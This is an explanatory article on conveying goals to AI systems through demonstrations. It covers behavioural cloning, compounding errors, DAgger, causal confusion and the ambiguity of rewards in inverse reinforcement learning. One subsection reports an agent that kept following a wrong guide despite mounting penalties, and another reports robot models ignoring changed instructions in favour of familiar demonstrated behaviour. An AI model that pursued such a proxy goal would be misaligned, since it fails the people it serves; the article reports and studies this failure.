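# Specifying goals to AI systems through demonstrations and other examples

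## What does it mean to give an AI system a goal by example?

People can convey a goal to an AI system by describing it in words or by showing it. They can show it by doing the task while the system records, providing a picture of the finished result, or giving a few sample answers. Roboticists have taught machines this way for decades and call it "learning from demonstration". Developers of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) also use examples, both in training a model and in the requests they send to it. In every case, the system has to generalise from a limited number of examples to situations it wasn't shown, and the examples usually allow more than one way to do so.

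Suppose a person wants a household robot to learn the way from the kitchen table to the front door. She walks there while the robot watches through its camera, going round a rug in the middle of the room and passing close to the wall. The robot might conclude that it should reach the door by any route, that it should keep off the rug on the way, or that it should stay near the wall. Her walk is consistent with all three, and the difference may never show as long as the furniture stays put. But if someone rolls up the rug, a robot that only has to reach the door will go straight across the floor, while one that has to stay near the wall will still take the longer route. If someone pushes the rug against the wall, the wall-following robot will drive over it.

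The *target* is the behaviour or result that the person wants from the system, such as arriving at the door with no wheel on the rug. An *example* is any instance that she shows the system to convey the target. A *demonstration* is an example in which someone performs the task, and it consists of the situations that arose and the actions taken in them. An *instruction* describes the target in words, such as "go to the door and keep off the rug". A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving outcomes or steps a numerical score, such as points for reaching the door and a deduction for every moment on the rug. A system can learn a policy directly by predicting the demonstrator's actions (behavioural cloning), or it can first infer the reward function that would explain them (inverse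 reinforcement learning).

One reason to give an AI system a goal by example is that often nobody can write the rule down. In *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020) say the case for demonstrations is strongest when people can perform the ideal behaviour but can neither script it easily nor express it as a quantity for a machine to optimise.

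The approach has early roots in office software. Halbert's *Programming by Example* (1984) summarized it as "Do What I Did". The user turns on a recorder and does a task with the ordinary commands, and the computer saves the steps as a program that it can run again. His SmallStar system, a working simulation of part of the Xerox Star office computer, offered this to people who did not want to learn a programming language. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) described a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. The network was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, and Pomerleau still only hoped to train it from a human driver. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) reported doing so with about five minutes of a person driving at roughly 4 miles per hour, using each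 camera image as the situation and the driver's steering direction as the action. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and could handle parts of the road that were not in its training data.

### What an example can record

Examples differ in what they record, and so in what they leave for the learner to fill in. The walk to the door could reach a machine in any of these forms:

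| Kind of example | What it records | For the walk to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | Situations and the action taken in each | The person steers the robot round the rug by remote control |
| Goal image | The finished state | A photograph of the robot at the door |
| Sketch or gesture | A rough path, shape or place | A line on a floor plan, or a finger pointing at the door |
| Video | The visible course of events, without motor commands | A film of the person walking |
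| Input-output pairs in a prompt | Sample questions with good answers, placed in a language model's input | Descriptions of other rooms, each with a good route |
| Fine-tuning transcripts | Whole exchanges or task records that show the wanted behaviour, used to change the model's parameters | Many conversations in which an assistant gives good routes |

A form of example that removes one doubt about the goal may create another. The photograph of the robot at the door shows no path, so it gives no reason to think the wall is part of the goal, but it also gives no sign that the rug matters.

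Recorded actions come closest to what a robot needs, but they must be translated into movements the robot can make. A robot that learns by watching a person may have a very different body, with wheels instead of legs, for example. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Calinon (2019) compares watching with kinesthetic teaching, in which the teacher moves the robot through the task by hand while its sensors record the motion. This makes the translation easier, but the teacher no longer performs the task herself and can control only a limited number of the robot's joints. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) treats the whole range of methods, from remote control to watching, as ways of gathering example mappings from states to actions.

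The last two rows of the table consist of text, like instructions, but this text relates to the target differently. "Keep replies to customers short and polite" describes the wanted replies, whereas a short, polite reply to a customer is one of them. A rough test is whether a system that behaved as wanted could have produced the text as its output. A sample reply passes the test, and like any other instance it has particulars that the description lacks, such as an exact length, a greeting or a customer's complaint about a late parcel. Any of these could be an *incidental feature*, something in an example that is not part of the target.

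The same divide appears when users choose computer files. In *SmallStar*, Halbert contrasts a user who types `delete *.BAS` with one who selects files on a screen. The typed command describes which files to delete. The other user sees A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS in a list and deletes the first and last. That selection fits the pattern `*.BAS`, but it also fits `A*.*` and `A*.BAS`, and deleting the two files on separate occasions would not show which pattern the user meant. The user searched the list mentally, so the recording did not capture the reason for the choice. Halbert therefore gave up on having SmallStar infer the reason. SmallStar assumed by default that the user had chosen an icon for its name, and it let the user correct that description afterwards, which is close to adding an instruction to the example.

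### From intention to behaviour

Things can go wrong at each of four steps: the person turns her intention into an example, the robot perceives the example, it infers a goal from what it perceived, and it acts on that goal.

Suppose the robot drives over a corner of the rug. The person may have cut the corner herself, so that her walk misrepresented what she intended. She may have walked correctly, but the beige rug was indistinguishable from the beige floor on camera. The robot may have detected the rug but inferred that only the door mattered. Or it may have inferred the right goal and taken the turn too wide. A bystander would see a wheel on the rug in every case, but each fault needs a different repair. The first needs a more careful demonstration, the second a better camera, and the third different examples or a sentence of instruction. The fourth is a steering problem, so teaching the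 robot more about the goal would not help.

Some systems make the later links hard to tell apart. ALVINN turned a camera image into a steering direction, with no separate place for an inferred goal. Pomerleau reported that at a fork in the road, the 1988 version could output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and that its steering command often swung back and forth between them as a result. Either branch would have kept the van on a road. There may be no definite answer to whether such a network learned the wrong goal or carried out the right one badly, and the practical course is to watch what it does in situations outside the training set.

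### Accurate examples and enough examples

Fidelity and sufficiency are easy to confuse, but a set of examples can have either one without the other. *Fidelity* is how accurately an example shows the target, without errors or misleading incidental features. *Sufficiency* is whether a set of examples rules out enough wrong goals for the learner to act well.

In *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Bensch and Hellström describe a case in which a correct demonstration leaves the goal ambiguous. A room holds balls and cubes in red, blue and green, and a teacher wants a robot to collect the balls. She steers it by remote control to a green ball and has it grip the ball. The robot identifies the shape and colour correctly, but the grip fits "take green balls", "take any ball", "take anything green" and "take anything at all". If any combination of the six kinds of object could be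 the target, there are 63 candidates, and the demonstration leaves 32. Gripping a red ball and a blue ball as well reduces these to eight. "Take anything at all" is still among them, because a correct grip can't rule out a target that includes more objects.

Bensch and Hellström show that richer perception can make this problem worse. If each object has one further property with four possible values, the 63 candidates become 16,777,215. A robot with no colour sensor, by contrast, could copy everything it perceived and still do the job. Limiting the candidates themselves does help. If the robot assumes that each property either has one required value or does not matter, it starts with only 12 candidates. A demonstration with a green ball leaves four of these, and a second with a red ball leaves two: "any ball" and "anything". Under this assumption, however, the robot cannot represent a target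 such as "blue or green balls". Some assumption of this kind has to come from outside the demonstrations, and it may be wrong.

In the driving case, fidelity and sufficiency conflicted. The human driver occasionally steered the wrong way for a moment, which is a lapse of fidelity. Good driving caused a more serious problem. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never saw what to do at the edge, and a flawless driver would have shown it the least about this. A network that drives for itself will sooner or later stray to the edge.

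Pomerleau dealt with the two faults separately. To supply the missing examples of recovery, he used software to shift each camera image sideways in quarter-metre steps, seven to the left and seven to the right, and adjust the correct steering direction for each. This produced 14 examples that no one had performed. To limit the effect of the driver's mistakes, he kept only 200 scenes in the training set and replaced 15 old ones with each new batch of 15. Five of the old scenes were chosen at random, so that wrong steering could not accumulate. The other ten were the scenes the network already handled best, because a long straight stretch would otherwise have overwritten what it had learned about curves.

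### Copying the action or pursuing the result

There remains the matter of how much of the demonstrator's method belongs to the target. Psychologists who study how children and apes learn from others have a pair of words for this. Imitation, in the narrower sense, means reproducing the way in which someone did a thing. Emulation means bringing about the same effect by other means, as *The direct perception hypothesis* defines it. (Engineers tend to use "imitation learning" for both.)

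Infants seem to switch between copying the goal and copying the movements, depending on what they see. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005), an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. When the hopping ended in a toy house, the infants usually just put the mouse in the house. When there was no house, they copied the hopping and the noises. The adult's movement was much the same in both cases, but an obvious end point changed what the infants copied.

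Whether infants copy a demonstrator's method also appears to depend on whether the demonstrator had a choice. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (2006), Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues showed 32 infants an adult making a toy dog enter a house through the chimney. For half of the infants, the door was locked during the demonstration, so the adult had to use the chimney. For the other half, it was open. All the infants then had an open door on their own turn. Thirteen of the 16 who had seen the adult choose the chimney freely used it at least once, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen the adult forced to use it. The study followed an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in which 69% of 14-month-olds copied an adult who switched on a light with her forehead while her hands were free, but only 21% did so when she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself.

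The usual interpretation is that infants in effect consider whether the demonstrator had to do it that way. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The chimney result came mainly from the second trial, with no significant difference in the first, and more than half the infants in each group put the dog through the door at some point. *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors* also reports a finding that is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. Infants as old as those in the forehead experiment watched a demonstrator whose hands were free hit a cup with her elbow, but they hit it with their hands.

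Older children often copy too much. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment by Horner and Whiten in which three- and four-year-olds copied even the needless steps of a demonstration, while chimpanzees who could see how the mechanism worked skipped those steps and pursued the goal directly. But when chimpanzees cannot see the mechanism, they copy everything about as often as children do, according to the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. Copying everything is reasonable for a learner who cannot tell which steps matter.

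A robot that has watched someone walk round a rug to reach a door often can't tell from the walk why she avoided the rug. If it copies her path, it keeps a detour that may no longer be needed. If it goes straight to the door, it may leave out the one part of the walk she cared about, perhaps because the rug is an heirloom or the varnish under it is wet.

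## How does a system get from demonstrations to behaviour?

Unlike behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning involves inferring why the person avoided the rug. Roboticists mostly use cloning because it turns the whole problem into ordinary prediction, for which good tools already exist.

### Behavioural cloning step by step

Suppose the person now steers the robot to the door by remote control. Twenty times a second, the robot saves its camera image and the command she is giving, so a drive of half a minute yields 600 pairs of a situation and an action. Training software pools the pairs from all her drives and ignores the order in which they occurred. A neural network takes in an image and puts out a probability for each possible command. The software then scores the network on how much probability it gave to the command that the person chose:

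loss = −Σ log π(a | s)

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the person's action in it, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives that action. The sum runs over all the pairs. If the policy gives the person's command a probability of 0.9, the pair adds 0.105 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.605. The software adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to reduce the total. The network then drives by receiving an image, issuing a command, receiving the image that results, and so on to the door.

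Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the same loss is the basis of language modelling, where the text so far is the situation and the next piece of text is the action. For a steering angle, engineers often penalise the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated angles instead.

The loss has no term for the door or the rug, so a wrong command receives the same penalty in training whether it would have put a wheel on the rug or moved the robot a harmless centimetre to one side.

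### Small errors and unfamiliar situations

A robot's mistakes affect the images it receives next, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. If the robot turns slightly too far, it may receive an image that no demonstration contained. Such a situation is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the situations that the examples covered. The robot is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it even further from those situations.

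Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage, which two of them had proved earlier. Let ε be the chance that the policy differs from the expert in a situation that the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

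One factor of T in the bound counts the steps at which the first mistake can happen, each with a probability of about ε. The other counts the steps that may go wrong afterwards, because training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the situations that follow a mistake. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the system would average 0.1 mistakes per run if no mistake led to others, but the bound allows an average of up to 10.

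Mistakes can actually grow with the square of the number of steps, as the bound allows. In an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. After a slip, its predictions stay wrong until another slip happens to correct them. With the same 100 steps and error rate, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong predictions per run.

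The effect also appears in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A simple controller learned to steer from the screen image by imitating a person's driving. Training it on more laps did not make it fall off less often, because the person's laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. Pomerleau had supplied the missing recovery examples by artificially shifting camera images.

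Ross and colleagues instead collect the missing situations with a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The expert drives first, and the learner trains to imitate her. Then the learner drives, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it gets into. DAgger adds these situations and actions to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In the kart game, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

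In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned Mario often got stuck when it ended up right against one. DAgger's later rounds included many of these situations, so Mario learned to get free.

DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant, where ε measures error in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the robot can get back from the edge of the rug in two steps, u is about 2, but it can be as large as T if a wrong turn sends the robot down a flight of stairs, and then the advantage over cloning disappears. The method also needs an expert who stays available, and many projects have only a fixed set of recordings.

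### When the square applies

For more than a decade, the T² bound was a standard argument for asking the expert again. Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning can do much better than the bound suggests, provided it uses the logarithmic loss given above. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall of the learner ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

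where n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a single point for reaching the door and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14 points, whether the route has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to the task's length, though still not with its square.

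The proof considers whole runs. A learner that matches the expert at every step of a run never meets an unfamiliar situation, so it can lose reward only in runs that contain a mismatch. The probability of such a run is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because both follow the same path until the first mismatch. The logarithmic loss suits this argument because the logarithms of the step probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability.

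This result assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's own and that the same parameters are used at every step. If each step has a separate policy, the quadratic dependence on the number of steps returns, and DAgger can help again. The quadratic dependence can also return when the expert's choices vary at random and every step earns reward, and in the worst case asking the expert more questions does not remove it.

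In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not make cloning worse. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, with other simulated bodies, longer runs made cloning much worse and affected DAgger less. It suggests this happened because the learner's policies could not represent the expert's. If so, the first condition is the main concern in practice. A robot that sees less than its teacher will often fail to meet it.

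Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cause a further difficulty. A learner can choose exactly the same word as the expert but can only approximate the same angle, so its actions differ from the expert's almost from the start of every run. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct control problems in which the learner's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the expert is smooth and predictable and the system settles by itself after a disturbance.

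Their construction uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other, and the learner has to imitate some correction. When they simulated such a system, doing nothing or sending random commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The result holds for every smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations alone, including those from inverse reinforcement learning. However, it is a worst case, and they also prove that simple cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

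Robot builders had already found a partial remedy in having the robot predict a chunk of several future actions and carry out some or all of them before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary cloning, which predicts single actions, on simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Chunking raised the success rate from 68.9% to 89.2% on a set of 90 tasks, and from 19.8% to 88.7% on another set of ten.

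Lazzati and colleagues tested whether committing to a chunk helps because it leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. Their policy made a fresh decision at every step but based it on an image from several steps earlier, and it reached 94.0% on the 90 tasks. Fewer errors had built up when the older image was taken, so it looks more like the demonstrations. In their worst-case analysis, the error after 20 steps can grow by a factor of about a million (2²⁰) with single actions, but only on the order of 121 with a chunk or delay of ten steps.

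Old images also help a policy imitate human habits. One person who demonstrated opening a drawer paused at the handle before pulling. The present image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy that receives only that image wavers between waiting and pulling. But old images explain only part of chunking's advantage. When the robot had to hang up a tool, the delayed policy succeeded in 51.6% of attempts and the chunking policy in 75.2%. The researchers attribute most of the remaining difference to the variety of time gaps over which a chunking policy learns to predict, which works like averaging several predictors.

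Rounding angles to a fixed list of values makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces error. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), this error adds to the ordinary error from limited data, and in the worst case both grow with the length of the task.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A policy can predict an expert's actions almost perfectly while relying on something that had no influence on the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings, the light accompanies braking so reliably that the first network learns to brake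 when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second network drives better despite having less information.

They then produced the effect on purpose. In Atari games, they printed the player's previous move as a small number on the screen and trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without it. The networks trained with the number needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network trained with the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on but worse at playing the game, so choosing between the two networks by prediction score would have selected the worse player.

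De Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without, but it covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The distance is firmer evidence because the ranges for collisions overlap. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats repetition of the previous action as a widespread form of the same problem. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago.

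Lazzati and colleagues also observe that policies with access to the full history usually perform very poorly, but they suspect a shortage of data, which could explain at least some of these failures. Each extra past image multiplies the number of possible inputs, so the same demonstrations cover them more thinly. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different repairs. More demonstrations of the same kind would improve coverage but leave a misleading cue in place.

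De Haan and colleagues' repair starts with a network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, each a guess about what the expert was responding to. The method finds the situations where these versions of the network disagree most and asks the expert what to do in them. For the walk to the door, one version might follow the wall and another avoid the rug, so the method would ask what to do when the rug lies against the wall. In their tests this took orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger. If no expert is available but the environment gives a reward, the method can instead run each version on the task and compare their scores.

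Causal confusion remains a problem for the large robot models of 2026, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *PerturBot* (2026) argues that adding more demonstrations doesn't help if the new recordings contain the same coincidences as the old ones, because the intended rule and the shortcut still lead to the same actions.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) measures how strong the pull of familiar behaviour can be. The experiments changed what a task required and recorded what π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, did. In 69% of 381 trials, it carried out a behaviour familiar from the demonstrations. In 27%, it followed the changed requirement at least approximately, compared with only 14% for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. Excluding trials where the familiar behaviour was still acceptable raises π0.5's 69% to 87%. The trials were designed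 to provoke this failure, so the percentages don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They also don't show which cue led to each failure.

A bookshelf experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) traced a robot's failures to a coincidence in its demonstrations. The robot had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each movement occurred more often with one background colour. When the robot was tested against a white background, its failures traced back to demonstrations that combined white with the horizontal pull. Rebalancing the demonstrations brought its success rate to 84%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) instead changes the training so that a model is less able to use such visual cues, which often eliminates its reliance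 on them. Both remedies assume that somebody has at least suspected the coincidence.

### An agent that followed a bad guide

A learner can pick up a misleading cue from a demonstrator even when training never rewards imitation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent gained reward for visiting the right next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, another bot that knew the order often visited the spheres too, and it sometimes vanished partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route.

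The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it as the penalties mounted, although it could observe its own reward, and scored far below an agent that moved at random. It could still get round obstacles and keep up with its partner, so it had lost none of its skill. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for the first failure, in which a system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but was not the intended one. As long as the partner was right, following it had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order.

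The agent's original developers had noticed the weakness. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), they call it unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts, and they suggest training it alongside experts of varying quality. Shah and colleagues make the same suggestion, but they tested more varied training on a different game, CoinRun, where it prevented the failure.

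The case is an early and clear illustration. Researchers found it by accident, unlike many of the examples that Shah and colleagues present, but a single agent in a small simulated world can't show how often such failures happen. Later research has focused on preventing and predicting them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to keep the worst shortfall across possible environments small. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained agents to seek objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, then offered them a choice between two objects. A model with only a few parameters fitted the agents' choices well. Mazes with two objects are much simpler than a household, though, and predicting which of several goals a large robot model will pursue remains an open problem.

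### Inferring the goal from the route

Inverse reinforcement learning compares what the person did with what she could have done. For this it needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a demonstrator's actions follow from her goal. The usual one is the softmax or Boltzmann model, in which people mostly choose the better option but sometimes a worse one, and bad mistakes are rarer than slight ones. Applied to whole routes, it gives

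P(route | goal) = exp(β × value of the route) / Σ exp(β × value of each possible route)

The value of a route is its total reward under the goal in question. The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the best route. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

P(goal | route) ∝ P(route | goal) × P(goal)

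P(goal) is the *prior*, how probable the goal seemed before the demonstration, and the result is the *posterior*. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) traces the approach to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. The usual version, which *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, applies the softmax to each action separately and multiplies the probabilities. The walk to the door needs only a single choice between two routes.

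Suppose that β = 1, each step reduces the person's reward by 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to three goals. Under goal A, the person only wants to reach the door. Under goal B, crossing the rug reduces her reward by a further 5. Under goal C, leaving the wall reduces it by a further 5. In the first room, the short route has four steps, leaves the wall and crosses the rug. She takes the long route, which has six steps and keeps to the wall.

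| Goal | Value of short route | Value of long route | Probability of taking the long route | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the door | −4 | −6 | 0.119 | 0.06 |
| B: also avoid the rug | −9 | −6 | 0.953 | 0.47 |
| C: also keep to the wall | −9 | −6 | 0.953 | 0.47 |

For goal A, the probability is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.119. The three probabilities add up to about 2.02, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. The walk nearly rules out the plain goal, since someone who only wanted to reach the door would seldom take two needless steps, but it doesn't distinguish the rug from the wall. If she takes the same route again, the posterior for A falls to 0.008 and the other two rise to 0.496 each. Those two stay equal however often she repeats the route, an example of a general limit on what can be inferred about rewards from behaviour.

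In the second room, the rug lies along the wall. The short route of four steps now follows the wall and crosses the rug, and the long route of six steps leaves the wall to go round the rug. She takes the long route again. The robot uses the posteriors from the first room as its new priors.

| Goal | Prior | Value of short route | Value of long route | Probability of taking the long route | Posterior |
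|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the door | 0.06 | −4 | −6 | 0.119 | 0.015 |
| B: also avoid the rug | 0.47 | −9 | −6 | 0.953 | 0.984 |
| C: also keep to the wall | 0.47 | −4 | −11 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |

The robot still has to turn these probabilities into a route. Ramachandran and Amir showed that a learner minimises its expected loss by acting on the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the robot had seen only the demonstration in the first room and then had to cross the second, it would drive over the rug. Under the averaged reward, the short route is worth −6.35 and the long one −8.35, because the possible penalties for the rug and the wall cancel out and the routes differ only in their number of steps. After the second demonstration, the values are −8.92 and −6.00, so the robot goes round the rug.

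The second room was informative because B and C called for different routes there. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the method by starting the next demonstration where it should reduce the uncertainty most. A designer can also use the remaining uncertainty to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out another advantage, which is that the method can use partial and imperfect demonstrations. The drawback is the computation required. Realistic problems have far too many possible reward functions to list, so the software samples them and works out the best behaviour for each sample. It also needs to know which other routes existed and where they led, which a cloner doesn't need to know.

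The figure of 0.98 depends on β and the list of goals, neither of which came from the demonstrations. With β = 0.5, goal A has a probability of 0.14 after the first room instead of 0.06, because the model then treats a needless detour as a more likely mistake. With β = 2, the probability drops to 0.009. If the robot had also considered a fourth goal, under which the person dislikes both crossing the rug and leaving the wall, B would have a probability of 0.87 after both rooms and the new goal 0.11.

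Researchers still treat the softmax model as the standard in 2026, although *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that models of irrational behaviour can replace it. The choice of model affects what the robot infers. If the person took the long way because a sofa hid the short one from her, a robot that assumes she saw both routes will wrongly conclude that she was avoiding the rug.

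## Why can the same demonstrations fit several goals?

Even a perfect model of the person and unlimited demonstrations usually leave more than one possible goal.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. One of them is zero everywhere. If nothing in the room earns or loses a point, walking round the rug is as good as crossing it or staying at the table. Martin notes in lecture slides on the method that this zero reward satisfies all the method's constraints. Early algorithms therefore broke the tie by choosing the reward under which the demonstration beat the alternatives by the widest margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a later objection that this treats the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative.

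The softmax model rules out the empty reward without a tie-breaker. Someone with no preferences would choose at random, so a person who goes round the rug ten times out of ten almost certainly has a preference. However, many other reward functions still fit the demonstrations.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

A reward function is *partially identifiable* if several candidates would remain even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which candidates remain under the three behavioural models that most of the field uses. They assume the learner knows the person's policy completely, so two reward functions are indistinguishable if they lead to the same policy under the behavioural model.

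The policy depends on two things besides the reward. The *transition function* gives the probability of each outcome of each action. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, ten points one step away are worth nine now.

| Behavioural model | How the person chooses | What her behaviour leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | She always takes a best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every situation |
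| Boltzmann-rational | She applies the softmax to the value that each action would have if she chose perfectly afterwards | Potential shaping, and redistribution among chance outcomes |
| Maximal causal entropy | She maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied | The same two changes |

Demonstrations fit the most goals under the optimal model, because a person who never makes a mistake doesn't reveal how bad the mistakes would be. Suppose that she can leave the house with her coat, without it or through the window, and always takes her coat. A learner that assumes perfect choices can't tell whether she would rather go without a coat or climb out of the window. If she chooses by softmax, she occasionally does each, and the learner can tell which she prefers from how often she does it.

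Redistribution among chance outcomes means changing the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same. If a step is equally likely to land on either of two floorboards, raising the reward for one by a point and lowering the reward for the other by a point doesn't change her choices.

### Moving a reward along the route

Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation s. Then change the reward R for a step from s to the next situation s′ as follows:

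R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Roughly speaking, the person receives an advance when she arrives somewhere and repays it when she leaves. On a route through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions to her total reward are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. Discounting shrinks the last term towards zero as the route gets longer. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from s₀, so the best route doesn't change.

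Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three situations, which could be the table, the coat hooks and the door. The person can go from the table straight to the door or stop at the hooks first. Suppose that leaving without a coat is worth 5 points, leaving with one is worth 6, and γ = 0.9. If Φ is −10 at the hooks and 0 elsewhere, the reward for the step to the hooks changes by 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the reward for the step from the hooks to the door rises by 10.

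| | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Table to door | 5 | 5 |
| Table to hooks | 0 | −9 |
| Hooks to door | 6 | 16 |
| Value of going straight out | 5 | 5 |
| Value of fetching the coat | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | −9 + 0.9 × 16 = 5.4 |

Under the original reward, she likes having her coat, while under the shaped reward, she hates going to the hooks and is very relieved to leave them. Fetching the coat is better by 0.4 points under both rewards. Her mistakes don't help to tell the rewards apart, because under the softmax model with β = 1 she fetches the coat 60% of the time in both cases.

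In the first room, a penalty for crossing the rug and a penalty for leaving the wall fit the demonstrations equally well for the same reason. Without discounting, moving the penalty from the step that crosses the rug to the earlier step that leaves the wall is a case of potential shaping.

More data or a better algorithm can't break such a tie. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that both rewards produce data with exactly the same distribution, so no method that uses only the data can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general situations and actions, including continuous ones, and adds that rewards in situations the demonstrator never reaches are also undetermined. For example, if she never goes upstairs, her behaviour doesn't show what she wants there.

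To get a unique answer, researchers often pick one candidate reward by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses one based on the logarithm of the policy. In the coat example, this would give −0.51 for going to the hooks, −0.91 for going straight to the door and 0 for the last step. These numbers reproduce her choices exactly, but they are only another way of writing how often she makes each one, so they may not be her actual reward.

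### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is mostly harmless if the robot only has to act in the environment where it learned. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, every remaining candidate goal ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the transition function and discount factor stay the same. Under the optimal model, the candidates share the same best policies but may rank the others differently. Even this requires the person to show every best action. If two routes are equally good and she always takes the same one, the learner can't infer that the other is just as good.

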